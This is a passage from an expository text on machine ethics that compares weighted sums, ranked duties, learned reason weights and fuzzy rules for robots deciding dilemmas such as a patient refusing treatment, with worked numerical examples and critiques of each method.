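Under MedEthEx's clauses, a fully autonomous refusal stands no matter how much harm is at stake, whereas under the repaired sum it stands only because the harm scale stops at 2. If a designer added a third level of harm, rated +3 for trying again and −3 for accepting the refusal, the harm would contribute 6 × 21 = 126. With a large benefit, the total would be 170, and the doctor would have to try again.

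A weighted sum reproduces every verdict in the GenEth paper's six driving cases without respacing the degrees, using weights of 3 for preventing harm, 2 for staying in lane and 1 for each of the other duties. In case 4, for example, where a driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind, taking over is ahead by (1 × 1) − (2 × 1) + (4 × 3) = 11. The same weights settle the invented case of the driver who swerves to avoid a child, in which GenEth's principle ranked each action above the other. Taking over scores (2 × 2) − (2 × 1) − (4 × 3) = −10, so the car leaves the driver in control.

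However, weights of 7 for staying in lane and 2 for preventing harm also fit the six cases. With these weights, taking over scores 14 − 2 − 8 = 4, so the car steers back into the lane and hits the child. Adding removes the conflicts between clauses but can't supply the missing verdicts. Its advantage is that an ethicist who saw the second set of weights would immediately ask why staying in lane counts more than three times as much as preventing harm.

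### Even spacing in the learned clauses

The clauses of MedEthEx and GenEth don't add degrees across duties, but within each duty they do subtract one action's degree from another's, which also assumes that the degrees are evenly spaced. For example, preventing some harm instead of causing some (+1 against −1) counts the same as preventing severe harm instead of neither preventing nor causing harm (+2 against 0).

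This makes no difference in MedEthEx. The two actions always have opposite ratings on harm and on benefit, and trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, so each differential that occurs can come from only one pair of ratings. If the levels stay in order, a designer could renumber any scale and preserve the rule by adjusting the minimums in its clauses. In this dilemma, the clauses are more robust than the weighted sum, which works with some numberings and fails with others.

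GenEth's cases don't have this symmetry. In the hay bale case, taking over scores −1 on preventing collisions and leaving the driver in control scores −2, so taking over scores 1 higher. From this, GenEth learned the clause "collision at least +1". The clause also applies when one action scores 0 and the other −1, so GenEth extends a verdict about making a serious collision less serious to cases of avoiding a slight one.

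The later eldercare robot has a similar problem. On autonomy, reminding the patient again scores 0, warning him scores −1 and notifying the overseer scores −2. An ethicist might well think the step from warning to notifying is much bigger than the step from reminding to warning. The robot's principle can't reflect this unless somebody renumbers the levels.

A designer could avoid the assumption by learning from pairs of ratings instead of differentials. But a scale from −2 to +2 has 25 pairs and only nine differentials, so the ethicists would have to judge many more cases. An easier precaution is to ask them which steps on a scale are larger before choosing the numbers.

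### Ranking reasons instead of adding them

Another possibility is to do without numbers. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, point to work by the philosopher John Horty, who treats reasons as *defaults*, meaning rules that hold unless something defeats them. A program can put such rules in order of priority and follow the highest-ranked one that applies. Four ranks are enough for MedEthEx:

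1. If the refusal is fully autonomous, accept it.
2. If any harm or a large benefit is at stake, try again.
3. If the refusal is doubtful, accept it.
4. If a small benefit is at stake, try again.

This list gives the correct verdict in all 18 cases. The fourth rule never determines a verdict, because every refusal is either fully autonomous or doubtful. The list involves no addition or subtraction, and its verdicts don't depend on how far apart the levels are. It still needs degrees, since a large benefit and a small one have different ranks.

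The ranking and the repaired sum agree on all 18 cases but can disagree on others. Suppose the virus medicine in case 2 would also make the patient slightly less infectious to his family, and this second small benefit counts as much as the first. In the sum, the two benefits add up to 44, which is more than 40, so the doctor should try again. In the ranking, two small benefits still rank as small, so the doctor should accept the refusal. A designer could give the pair its own place in the ranking, but ten reasons can form 1,013 combinations of two or more.

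Baum and colleagues use an imaginary hospital robot to explore the choice between ranking and adding. The robot looks after up to three patients and has to return to a charging station before its battery runs out. A patient may request anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The robot knows how likely each task is but doesn't learn which one is needed until it responds, because patients might otherwise exaggerate to get faster service.

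Baum and colleagues describe a robot that has enough power to resuscitate a patient but not to get back to its charger afterwards. If other emergencies are likely later, maximising expected utility may require the robot to leave and recharge instead. Baum and colleagues think it should stay, partly because nobody would trust a robot that had been seen abandoning a dying patient. They therefore rank moral principles and let the highest-ranked principle that applies determine which actions are permissible. The robot considers how useful an action is only when choosing among the permissible ones. If several applicable principles share the highest rank, the robot may do only what all of them permit, which could be nothing.

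Strict priority works well when it is certain which principles apply, but under uncertainty even a tiny chance of an emergency can override every other consideration. Suppose the robot's battery is low and a request has a 1% chance of being for resuscitation, in which case the robot must answer, and a 99% chance of being for water, in which case it must recharge. If saving a life has absolute priority, the robot has to answer this request and every later one that might be an emergency. It will eventually run out of power and be unable to help anyone.

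Baum and colleagues handle uncertainty by multiplying the importance of each principle by the probability that it applies, then adding up the results for each action. If the emergency principle is 50 times as important as the charging principle, answering scores 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 and charging scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the robot recharges. If it is 200 times as important, answering scores 2, so the robot answers. Giving the emergency principle infinite weight would bring back strict priority.

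With finite weights, nobody can guarantee what the robot will do. Baum and colleagues admit they couldn't verify that it would always try to save a life if there was even the smallest hope. They accept this for many uses, but for systems such as autonomous weapons they want moral principles that override everything else, even if the system sometimes has to stop working.

### Whether reasons add up

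The case for adding is that reasons seem to accumulate. Someone who would not cancel a holiday because of any one of bad weather, a slight cold or a busy week at work might cancel it because of all three. A ranking can't explain this without a separate entry for the combination. Baum and colleagues compare reasons to physical forces, which combine by addition, so they add an action's moral support to its usefulness. However, they say simple summation may be even more controversial than their way of combining importance with probability.

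In their own example, the choice between addition and multiplication changes which option is favoured. One option has moral support of 18 and usefulness of 3, and another has 10 of each. Addition favours the first option by 21 to 20, while multiplication favours the second by 100 to 54. The comparison with forces doesn't help much, because physicists measure all forces in the same unit. If the robot's designers had measured usefulness in units half as large, the totals would be 18 + 6 = 24 and 10 + 20 = 30, and addition would also favour the second option. Before adding two quantities, a designer has to know how much of one is worth a given amount of the other, and an arbitrary choice of units can settle that by accident.

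Adding also makes double counting a more serious problem. In case 3, the harm and the benefit consist of the same few months of life. With the weights of 21 and 11, they contribute 42 + 22 = 64 to the score for trying again, against 40 for a doubtful refusal. If the raters counted the months only as a harm, trying again would lead by just 42 to 40, and if they counted them only as a benefit, it would score 22 and the verdict would change.

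A plain sum also assumes that each reason's strength stays the same whatever else is true. A promise made under threat, for example, may count less than one made freely. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit represent reasons of different weights in a network of arguments, and a program can adjust reasons' strengths before adding them.

Other critics object that if reasons are added, enough trivial ones can outweigh a grave one. Lucas and Comstock describe a doctor who should give medicine to Peter, who will die without it, rather than to Paul, who has a small, tolerable pain. If Peter's death counts for 1,000 and Paul's pain for 1, adding gives the right answer. But it also implies that the doctor should let Peter die if the medicine would relieve 1,001 people like Paul. Some philosophers accept this implication, while others see it as a reason to reject adding.

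Giving life strict priority over minor pain avoids that conclusion. But then a hospital could never spend money on relieving minor pain if spending it elsewhere had even a tiny chance of saving a life, which is just as hard to accept. An advisor that handles one patient at a time is unlikely to face either extreme, so a finite weight for a serious harm seems good enough.

### Replacing the duties with welfare

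These difficulties arise because there are several duties to combine. Lucas and Comstock argue that an artificial agent may eventually need only one duty, to *satisfice* expected welfare, which means finding an action that is good enough rather than the best one. They count an action as good enough if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy.

One reply to the complaint that nobody can put a number on moral values is that the task resembles rating pain from 1 to 10 for a doctor. People find the doctor's question frustrating, but with some encouragement they usually come up with a number or a range. Another reply is that systems built on Ross's duties need numbers just as much.

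Lucas and Comstock's imaginary agent, HedonMed, treats autonomy as one ingredient of welfare, because feeling in control of one's life is a large part of living well. At first, it would reach much the same verdicts as EthEl. When it lacked the time or information for a full calculation, it would use rules of thumb that resemble Ross's duties. Over time, its verdicts could diverge dramatically from EthEl's. As they understand EthEl, it never overrides a patient's fully autonomous decision, whereas HedonMed would do so on the rare occasions when welfare required it.

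The divergence could begin with case 1, where a religious patient refuses an antibiotic. Another conversation might distress him a little, but it might save his life. Expected welfare therefore seems to favour trying again, unless the conversation would be very upsetting or had almost no chance of success. HedonMed could match the ethicists' verdict by counting interference with an autonomous decision as an enormous loss of welfare, but then its estimate of welfare would already include the weight of autonomy.

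A single quantity, such as welfare, also requires judgement. Lucas and Comstock describe a family arguing over whether a dying relative should take morphine. One side stresses relief from pain and anxiety, and the other stresses clarity of mind, dependence on drugs and the example that taking it would set. All of these may affect welfare, but the family still has to decide how much each one counts. Satisficing makes the task a little easier because the agent only has to identify which actions are good enough, not rank them. But the agent still has to multiply degrees of happiness by probabilities, which requires the distances between degrees to be meaningful.

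HedonMed's agreement with ethicists would also be hard to use as evidence that welfare is all that matters, because its designers would first calibrate it on expert judgements. Later, it would take people's reactions into account and withhold any decision so uncaring that they would switch it off.

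## Estimating strengths that change with context

In a plain weighted sum, no fact can change how much another counts. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) proposed a model in which every reason has a numerical weight that other facts can raise, lower or cancel. A program then estimates the numbers from verdicts.

A *reason* is a fact that speaks for or against an action, so it plays the same role as a feature in GenEth. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that right and wrong don't come in degrees. But one reason can favour an action more strongly than another does, so the model has to turn these graded reasons into a yes-or-no answer about each action.

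### Atomism, holism and default weights

Philosophers disagree about whether a reason's strength can change from one situation to another. *Atomism* is the view that a fact which counts for an action in one situation counts for it equally in every other. Jonathan Dancy compares this view to a kitchen scale, on which a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is in the pan. He instead defends *holism*, the view that the same fact can be a strong reason in one situation, a weak one in another and no reason at all in a third.

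The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* collects several of Dancy's examples of how context changes a reason. A promise normally gives someone a reason to keep it, but perhaps not if it was made under coercion. A stranger's need for help is a stronger reason to help when nobody else is around, and a weaker one when the trouble is the stranger's own fault. Someone's enjoyment of an activity is normally a reason to help them do it, but it becomes a reason against helping if the activity is humiliating people.

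An atomist can answer many such examples by describing the reason more fully. Perhaps the real reason is that someone made a *free* promise, and free promises always count the same. Family relationships are harder to explain this way. Suppose a parent can save either her daughter Christy or two children who aren't hers. Most people think she may save Christy. Holists say the relationship makes Christy's life a stronger reason for her parent, while an atomist has to treat the relationship as an additional reason.

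Tucker, in *A Holist Balance Scale* (2023), gives holism a form that a programmer can use. Each reason has a *default weight*, which it has apart from any context, and some further fact must explain every departure from it. Alcaraz and colleagues adopt this view and allow three kinds of further fact:

- An *amplifier* makes a reason stronger.
- An *attenuator* makes a reason weaker.
- An *undercutter* removes a reason's weight altogether.

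Amplifiers and attenuators are together called *modifiers*. The encyclopedia compares modifiers to a dimmer. It calls undercutters disablers and compares them to an on/off switch. Dancy goes further than Tucker and thinks that no finite set of principles can describe how context affects reasons. If he is right, no designer could list all the modifiers, although an incomplete list might still be good enough for a narrow task.

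### The cake example

Alcaraz and colleagues explain their model with a story about a woman who has promised her mother that she will eat a piece of cake. She is on a video call with her mother, and her hungry niece is sitting next to her. She and her niece would both enjoy the cake. The niece stole a toy from another child earlier that day, so it seems unfair to reward her, but she sincerely regrets the theft. The mother notices that the girl is hungry and releases her daughter from the promise. The woman can eat the cake or give it to her niece.

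| Fact | Role | Default weight | Weight in this situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She promised to eat the cake | Reason for eating it | 2 | 0 |
| She would enjoy it | Reason for eating it | 2 | 2 |
| The niece is hungry | Reason for giving it | 3 | 3 |
| The niece would enjoy it | Reason for giving it | 2 | 2 |
| The niece stole a toy | Reason against giving it | 3 | 1 |
| The mother releases her | Undercuts the promise | 3 | 3 |
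| The niece regrets the theft | Attenuates the theft | 2 | 2 |

The release reduces the promise to 0, and the regret reduces the theft from 3 to 1. Eating the cake scores 0 + 2 = 2, and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. In this model, an option is permissible if no other option scores higher, and required if it is the only permissible one, so the woman has to give her niece the cake.

Without the release and the regret, the totals would be reversed: 2 + 2 = 4 for eating and 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 for giving. The two options would tie at 2 with only the release and at 4 with only the regret.

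Modifiers can have modifiers of their own. If the niece were only pretending to be sorry, the pretence would undercut her regret, and the theft would count for 3 again. The program starts with the facts that nothing else affects and works its way towards the reasons. This is possible only if no chain of modifiers leads back to its starting point.

### Adding or multiplying the modifiers

The regret has a weight of 2, but a formula has to determine what that does to the theft. Alcaraz and colleagues define four formulas. The *additive* one is

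weight in context = default weight + sum of amplifiers − sum of attenuators

with 0 as the lowest possible result. The *multiplicative* one is

weight in context = default weight × product of (1 + each amplifier) ÷ product of (1 + each attenuator)

Under both, any undercutter with a positive weight sets the result to 0. For the theft, the additive formula gives 3 − 2 = 1 and the multiplicative one gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2) = 1. The other two formulas, which mix adding and multiplying, also give 1.

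This agreement depends on the numbers in the story. If the theft had a default weight of 5, the regret would reduce it to 3 under the additive formula and to about 1.7 under the multiplicative one. Giving the cake away would then score 2 or about 3.3, respectively, compared with 2 for eating it. The woman could do either under the additive formula, but would still have to give the cake away under the multiplicative one.

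The additive formula also blurs the difference between weakening a reason and removing it. Regret with a weight of 3 or more would cancel the theft's weight completely, just as an undercutter would. Under the multiplicative formula, an attenuator can make a reason very weak but never removes it.

Christy's case gives another reason to prefer multiplying. Suppose each child's life has a weight of 5, and the relationship raises Christy's to 10, so that her parent may save her instead of the other two. This takes an amplifier of 5 under the additive formula or 1 under the multiplicative one. If the same amplifier is applied to a trivial benefit, such as a sweet for Christy with a weight of 0.1, multiplying raises the weight to only 0.2, but adding raises it to 5.1, so the parent would have to give Christy the sweet instead of saving a stranger's life. A designer could avoid this by giving the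 relationship a different weight for every benefit, but would then have to estimate many more numbers.

### Where the degrees go

GenEth's degrees and the weights used by Alcaraz and colleagues are different quantities. GenEth usually sorts actions into five categories, which are degrees that vary from case to case. Alcaraz and colleagues say their weights can be as fine-grained as anyone likes, but in their model a fact is either present in a case or absent, and its default weight is the same wherever it appears. The niece's hunger, for example, has a default weight of 3 whether she has missed a snack or has not eaten all day.

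A designer can still represent degrees by adding modifiers. The table below shows this for MedEthEx's dilemma about a patient who refuses treatment, with illustrative weights.

| Fact | Role | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Some harm is at stake | Reason for trying again | 2.5 |
| The harm is severe | Amplifies the harm | 1 |
| Some benefit is at stake | Reason for trying again | 1 |
| The benefit is large | Amplifies the benefit | 1.5 |
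| The patient has refused | Reason for accepting | 2 |
| The refusal is fully autonomous | Amplifies the refusal | 5 |

With the additive formula, these six numbers reproduce all 18 of MedEthEx's verdicts. A doubtful refusal counts for 2, which is more than a small benefit (1) but less than some harm or a large benefit (2.5 each). A fully autonomous refusal counts for 7, which is more than severe harm and a large benefit together (3.5 + 2.5 = 6).

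This is the method of splitting a scale into yes-or-no columns and giving each column a weight. It doesn't require the levels to be evenly spaced. A weighted sum of MedEthEx's original ratings failed because the step from a doubtful to a fully autonomous refusal was too small. With separate columns, that step has its own weight, which a program can estimate from the verdicts.

### Estimating the weights from verdicts

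The program needs to know the structure in advance, meaning which facts are reasons and which facts modify them. It also needs a set of cases with verdicts. It then looks for weights that reproduce the verdicts, using a *genetic algorithm*, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection:

1. Create ten lists of weights. Each list has one number between 0 and 5 for every fact, and all the numbers start at 2.5.
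2. Score each list by counting the training cases in which it gives exactly the right set of permissible options.
3. Keep the lists with high scores.
4. Replace 40% of the lists with new ones, made by cutting two lists at the same point and swapping their ends.
5. In the new lists, replace one weight, chosen at random, with a random number between 0 and 5.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 (for 100 rounds in the experiments) and returns the best list it has found. All the lists start out identical, so swapping their ends changes nothing until the random replacements make them different.

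Here is how one lucky replacement could help in the cake example. The verdicts come from the default weights in the story. Each pair of totals, calculated with the additive formula, lists eating first and giving second.

| Case | Verdict | All weights 2.5 | Regret changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original story | Give | 2.5 and 5 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| No release and no regret | Eat | 5 and 2.5 | 5 and 2.5 |
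| The original story, but the niece isn't hungry | Eat | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 1 |

The starting list gets two verdicts right and ties on the third. Once the regret drops to 1, the list gets all three right, and the program will probably keep it.

### How well it predicts verdicts

Alcaraz and colleagues tested the program on artificial cases. They generated a large random structure with five options, gave every fact a weight, and used one of the formulas to calculate the verdicts for 500 random cases, each containing only some of the facts. The program, which was not given the weights, learned from 200 cases and had to predict the verdicts in the other 300.

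With the additive formula, the system predicted about 90% of the verdicts correctly for 50 facts and well over 80% for 100. This is impressive given how little data it learned from, since 50 facts can combine in about a quadrillion ways if none modifies another.

The researchers next introduced errors into the training data by replacing some verdicts with random sets of options. Even when each verdict had a 40% chance of replacement, accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%, about the same as with clean data. This result probably overstates how well the program would handle human mistakes. Random errors follow no pattern, so no list of weights can fit many of them. But if most experts overrated harm, their errors would be consistent, and the program would learn to overrate harm too.

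The resistance to noise surprised the researchers, who suspected that much of it came from the structure. To test this, they skipped the learning and gave every fact a weight of 2.5.

| Formula | Learned weights | Equal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3% | 62.0% | 28.3 |
| Multiplicative | 92.1% | 69.1% | 23.0 |
| First mixed formula | 94.7% | 72.6% | 22.1 |
| Second mixed formula | 94.6% | 72.5% | 22.1 |

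Choosing one of the five options at random would be right at most 20% of the time, so the structure alone improves accuracy a great deal. Alcaraz and colleagues write that good weights account for around 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but in their results the gain is 22 to 28 points. The range they state is closer to the gap between equal weights and a perfect score, which is 27 to 38 points.

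Even the smaller gain may not come entirely from learning which reasons are stronger. Equal weights produce many ties, especially under the additive formula, where every total is a multiple of 2.5. Slightly unequal weights would break these ties, and some of the resulting verdicts would be right by luck.

In all these tests, the researchers corrupted the verdicts but gave the program the correct structure, which experts would have to supply in a real application. Experts might overlook an undercutter, or treat the niece's regret as a reason for giving her the cake when it only weakens a reason against doing so. Since the structure accounts for most of the accuracy, these mistakes could matter more than wrong verdicts, but the experiments didn't measure their effect.

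### Why a good fit does not measure moral strength

Very different weights can produce the same verdicts. In the cake example, the list with the regret at 1 reproduces all three verdicts, but it makes the niece's hunger and her enjoyment of cake equally strong reasons. The story's default weights, which produced those verdicts, make hunger the stronger reason.

Some of this freedom is harmless, because under the additive formula doubling every weight doubles every total and changes no verdict. Only the ratios between weights can matter. The weight of an undercutter is even less informative, since the mother's release would cancel the promise completely whether its weight were 0.1 or 3.

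Other differences affect new cases. Suppose the promise had a weight of 4 instead of 2, with the other default weights as in the story. All three training verdicts would stay the same, because the mother has cancelled the promise in two of the cases and eating already wins in the third. Now consider a niece who never stole anything and a mother who insists on the promise. With the original weight, giving the cake wins by 5 to 4. With the promise at 4, eating it wins by 6 to 5. Both lists fit all the training cases but give opposite verdicts on whether the woman should keep her promise.

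Similarly, accurate predictions are poor evidence that modifiers work the way the chosen formula assumes. Alcaraz and colleagues also produced verdicts with one formula and had the program learn from them with another. With every combination, the program predicted between 90% and 96% of the verdicts correctly. The additive formula did better on verdicts from each of the other three formulas (about 95%) than on its own (90.3%). The researchers saw this as good news because a designer can get good predictions without knowing the right formula.

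The philosopher Dalia Drai objected that theories like this one have no principled way to assign default weights. Tucker replies that people can work backwards from what is permissible to the weights that would explain it, much as scientists infer things they can't observe. The genetic algorithm automates this kind of inference. Working backwards is reasonable, but verdicts usually narrow each weight to a range, and the algorithm returns one number from that range with no measure of the range's width. The researchers could have measured this problem in the artificial cases, where they knew the true weights, but they reported how many verdicts the program predicted and not how close its weights came to the true ones.

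A designer could run the algorithm many times and compare the lists that fit equally well. If the weight of a promise ranged from 1 to 4 across these lists, reporting it as 2.3 would be misleading. The designer could also look for a case where the lists lead to different answers, such as the one with the honest niece, and ask the experts about it.

### Compared with GenEth

Unlike GenEth, the genetic algorithm can work with contradictory verdicts, because it looks for the weights that reproduce the most verdicts. This makes it easier to use with a panel of experts who sometimes disagree, but a contradiction no longer alerts anyone to a missing feature.

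GenEth also produces a principle that an ethicist can read and criticise. The newer model produces a list of numbers, which is harder to assess as a whole. Its individual decisions are easy to trace, though. Someone who asked why the niece should get the cake could learn that the promise no longer counted and that her regret had reduced the strength of the theft to 1.

Both systems depend on experts to identify what matters. A GenEth ethicist only has to list features and rate them, but experts using the newer system also have to decide whether each fact is a reason or a modifier and, if it is a modifier, which reason it modifies. Philosophers disagree about this even in simple cases, as the example of Christy showed.

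### Later work

Alcaraz and colleagues (2024) said that their system was not ready for real use and that nobody had tested it on real-world data. Streit's doctoral thesis, *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions* (2024), developed the model further and tested its accuracy and robustness. Nobody seems to have tested the model on the verdicts of real ethicists yet.

Some researchers have since used reasons, without numerical weights, in machines that learn by trial and error. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns which reasons create obligations and which obligations take priority. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) mentions the model of Alcaraz and colleagues as one way to formalise reasons, but it too ranks reasons by priority.

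Tucker raises a more basic challenge in *The Weight of Reasons* (2025), arguing that one number per reason is not enough. A reason's *justifying weight* is how good it is at making an action permissible, and its *requiring weight* is how good it is at making a permissible action required. These can differ. For example, the pleasure of a restaurant meal is enough to make it permissible to eat out instead of giving the money to charity, but it doesn't make eating out a duty.

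*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this theory into a formal model. In one example, which uses numbers from Tucker's book, someone can rescue a child from a burning building but would be severely burned doing so.

| Option | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stand by and avoid the burns | 500 | 0 |
| Save the child | 100 | 100 |

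An option is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the other option's requiring weight. Standing by is permissible because 500 is more than 100, and saving the child is permissible because 100 is more than 0. The rescue is therefore heroic but optional, which is what most people think. A model with a single weight per reason can't produce this result unless the totals are equal. With weights of 500 and 100, it would classify the rescue as impermissible.

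Adding a third option changes the answer. Suppose the person has also promised to meet a friend at a café, and the promise has a requiring weight of 25. Going to the café also avoids the burns, so avoiding them is no reason to stand by rather than go to the café. Standing by then has a justifying weight of 0 against the promise's 25, and it becomes impermissible. Saving the child and going to the café are both permissible. The model of Alcaraz and colleagues gives each option one total for all comparisons, so it can't represent a reason that counts against one alternative but not another.

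A learning program that used Tucker's theory would need more information from experts. It would have to estimate two weights for each reason, and verdicts that name only the right action, like those used to train MedEthEx, would not be enough to tell the two weights apart. Experts would also have to say whether the other action would have been acceptable.

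## Representing degrees with fuzzy logic

Anyone rating a harm for MedEthEx has to call it either "some harm" or "severe harm", even if it seems to fall in between. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed in the 1960s, allows a harm to be partly both. Engineers have long used it to control washing machines and cameras. In machine ethics, researchers tried fuzzy cognitive maps in 2016. These are networks of concepts joined by positive and negative links of different strengths.

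Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, used fuzzy reasoning to decide when a car is justified in taking over from its driver, a problem the Andersons had given to GenEth. He objected that it was unclear how inductive logic programming could handle features that change continuously as new sensor readings arrive, such as how desirable it is to respect the driver's autonomy.

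### Membership degrees

An ordinary set has a sharp boundary. If "high severity" means 7 or more out of 10, a patient at 7 is in the set and a patient at 6.9 is not. A *fuzzy set* has a gradual boundary. Its *membership function* gives each value a *membership degree* from 0 to 1, which measures how well the value fits the set's label.

One common membership function has the shape of a trapezoid with corners at *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Membership rises from 0 at *a* to 1 at *b*, stays at 1 until *c*, and falls back to 0 at *d*. On the two slopes, the formulas are

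rising: (*x* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)  falling: (*d* − *x*) ÷ (*d* − *c*)

Here are three such curves for a patient's severity on a scale from 0 to 10, with corners invented for illustration:

| Label | Starts to fit at | Fits fully | Stops fitting at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | – | 0 to 2 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 2 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 8 |
| High | 5.5 | 8 to 10 | – |

A severity of 7 is "medium" to degree (8 − 7) ÷ (8 − 5.5) = 0.4 and "high" to degree (7 − 5.5) ÷ (8 − 5.5) = 0.6. The two degrees add up to 1 only because of where the corners are, and fuzzy logic doesn't require this. When severity rises from 6.9 to 7, membership in "high" rises by 0.04, whereas with the sharp boundary it would jump from 0 to 1.

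### Strength, fit and probability

The 7 in this example is a degree in the sense used so far, because it measures how strongly the feature is present. The 0.6 instead measures how well the word "high" describes a severity of 7. Neither number is a probability.

Suppose one patient's severity is definitely 7. A second patient is waiting for a test result, with a 60% chance that her severity is 9 and a 40% chance that it is 5. For both patients, "high" gets 0.6 and "medium" gets 0.4, but the numbers mean different things. The first patient's condition is a borderline case, and no test will change that. The second patient's condition is either clearly high or clearly medium, and the test will show which, so a robot might have good reason to wait for her result.

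Fit can also be high when probability is low. An action with a 1% chance of killing someone is unlikely to do harm, but a death would fit the word "severe" perfectly.

### From a patient's condition to a recommended action

Abeer Dyoub and Francesca Lisi of the University of Bari have built the most developed fuzzy system for the kind of dilemma that MedEthEx handles. In such a dilemma, a care robot brings a competent adult her medicine, and she refuses it. The robot can accept her decision, try again now or try again later.

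The system grew in stages. *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules* (2024) estimates the risk of physical harm to the patient. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, added rules for choosing an action, and Dyoub and Lisi (2026), in *fEDM+*, added a way to report which moral principles support it. The system works in four steps:

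1. It collects *ethically relevant factors*, which in this case are the severity of the patient's condition and her mental state, each from 0 to 10. A doctor supplies the severity. The robot judges her mental state from conversation, movement and facial expressions, and 10 means very bad.
2. It converts each number into membership degrees. This step is called *fuzzification*.
3. It applies risk rules, written by experts, to find how far the risk is low, medium or high.
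4. It applies decision rules, also written by experts, to get from the risk to an action.

The risk rules fit into a small table:

| Severity | Good mental state | Average mental state | Bad mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

Under the decision rules, the robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again now if it is high. Each rule also has a *certainty factor*, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the experts believe in it. The factor is 0.8 for rules about low risk, 0.7 for medium risk, and 0.9 for high risk.

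If a rule has two conditions joined by "and", the system takes the lower of their two degrees and multiplies it by the rule's certainty factor. In an example from the 2025 paper, a patient's severity is "high" to degree 0.9 and her mental state is "bad" to degree 0.8. With a certainty factor of 0.9, the statement "the risk is high" gets a degree of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Now take the patient whose severity is 7, and suppose that her mental state fits "average" perfectly. Four rules apply:

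| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medium severity and average mental state: medium risk | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |
| High severity and average mental state: high risk | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Medium risk: try again later | 0.28 × 0.7 | 0.196 |
| High risk: try again now | 0.54 × 0.9 | 0.486 |

Trying again now has the most support, so the robot does that.

The system can also reduce the risk to a single percentage before it applies the decision rules. This step, *defuzzification*, usually takes the centre of gravity of the area under the output curves. With a severity of 3.5 and a mental state of 2, the 2024 version calculated a risk of 35%. This figure is a position on a scale from very low to very high risk, not a 35% chance of harm.

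Experts can write and criticise these rules in their own words. A nurse who thinks that a very ill patient in a good mental state is at high risk can point to the cell in the table that gives a different risk level. But two nurses who agree on every cell may still disagree about which patients are very ill. The curves determine this, and the table doesn't show them.

The recommendation also changes less smoothly than the membership degrees. As severity rises, support for trying again "now" grows steadily, but the robot still has to choose one action. With these curves and an average mental state, it switches from "later" to "now" at a severity of about 6.4, a threshold nobody chose directly. If every certainty factor were the same, it would switch at 6.75. For a patient at 6.6, the robot's choice therefore depends on how much the experts trust their high-risk rules compared with their medium-risk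 rules. The certainty factors are acting as weights, although they are supposed to measure confidence.

Fuzzy degrees still have a practical benefit. Near the switch, the two actions have almost equal support, which a designer could use as a signal to call a human. MedEthEx can't give such a warning, because it assigns the same −2 to a harm that barely counts as severe and to the worst harm imaginable.

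### Scoring the principles behind a decision

In the 2026 version, experts label each rule with the principles behind it. When the robot recommends an action, the system scores each principle by adding up the rules that led to the action and carry that principle's label:

score of a principle = sum of (rule's activation × rule's certainty factor)

A rule's activation is the degree to which its conditions hold. For the patient with a severity of 7, two rules lead to trying again now. The risk rule contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the decision rule contributes 0.54 × 0.9 = 0.486. Both carry the labels nonmaleficence and beneficence, so each of these principles scores 0.54 + 0.486 = 1.026. The same calculation for trying again later shows what supported the action that lost:

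| Principle | Try again now | Try again later |
|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | 1.026 | 0 |
| Beneficence | 1.026 | 0.476 |
| Respect for autonomy | 0 | 0.196 |

Dyoub and Lisi hope that these scores will let people challenge a particular principle or rule instead of rejecting the whole system. The scores are easy to trace, but they are less informative about the decision than they seem. Every rule that leads to trying again is now labelled with both nonmaleficence and beneficence, so the two always tie, whatever is wrong with the patient. A single concern also counts twice, once in the risk rule and once in the decision rule.

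The autonomy score is a bigger problem. Trying again now scores 0 on autonomy, as if the action had no bearing on it, even though the robot is pressing a competent adult who has already said no. The scores record which principles support an action but not which ones it goes against. MedEthEx gives the same action −1 on autonomy.

### What a Petri net can check

Dyoub and Lisi check their rules by translating them into a *fuzzy Petri net*, a diagram with a circle for every statement, such as "severity is high", and a bar for every rule. Arrows run from a rule's conditions to its bar and from the bar to the rule's conclusion. A token in a circle means the statement holds to some degree, and each bar has its rule's certainty factor.

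The system has six rules, but some of them contain "or". Splitting those up gives 12 simple rules: one for each of the nine cells in the risk table, and three for decisions. An algorithm then follows the tokens from each starting point and lists every state they can reach. Dyoub and Lisi use the list to look for four kinds of error:

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rules | A rule needs a condition that nothing supplies, or reaches a conclusion that nothing uses | A rule mentions blood pressure, but the robot has no way to find it out |
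| Contradiction | The same facts lead to a conclusion and to its opposite | One chain of rules tells the robot to try again, and another tells it not to |
| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its start | High risk implies high severity, which implies high risk |
| Redundancy | A rule repeats another, or adds needless conditions to it | "High severity and bad mental state: high risk", when "high severity: high risk" is already a rule |

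These are useful checks, especially for a long list of rules that several people have edited. The case study passed all four.

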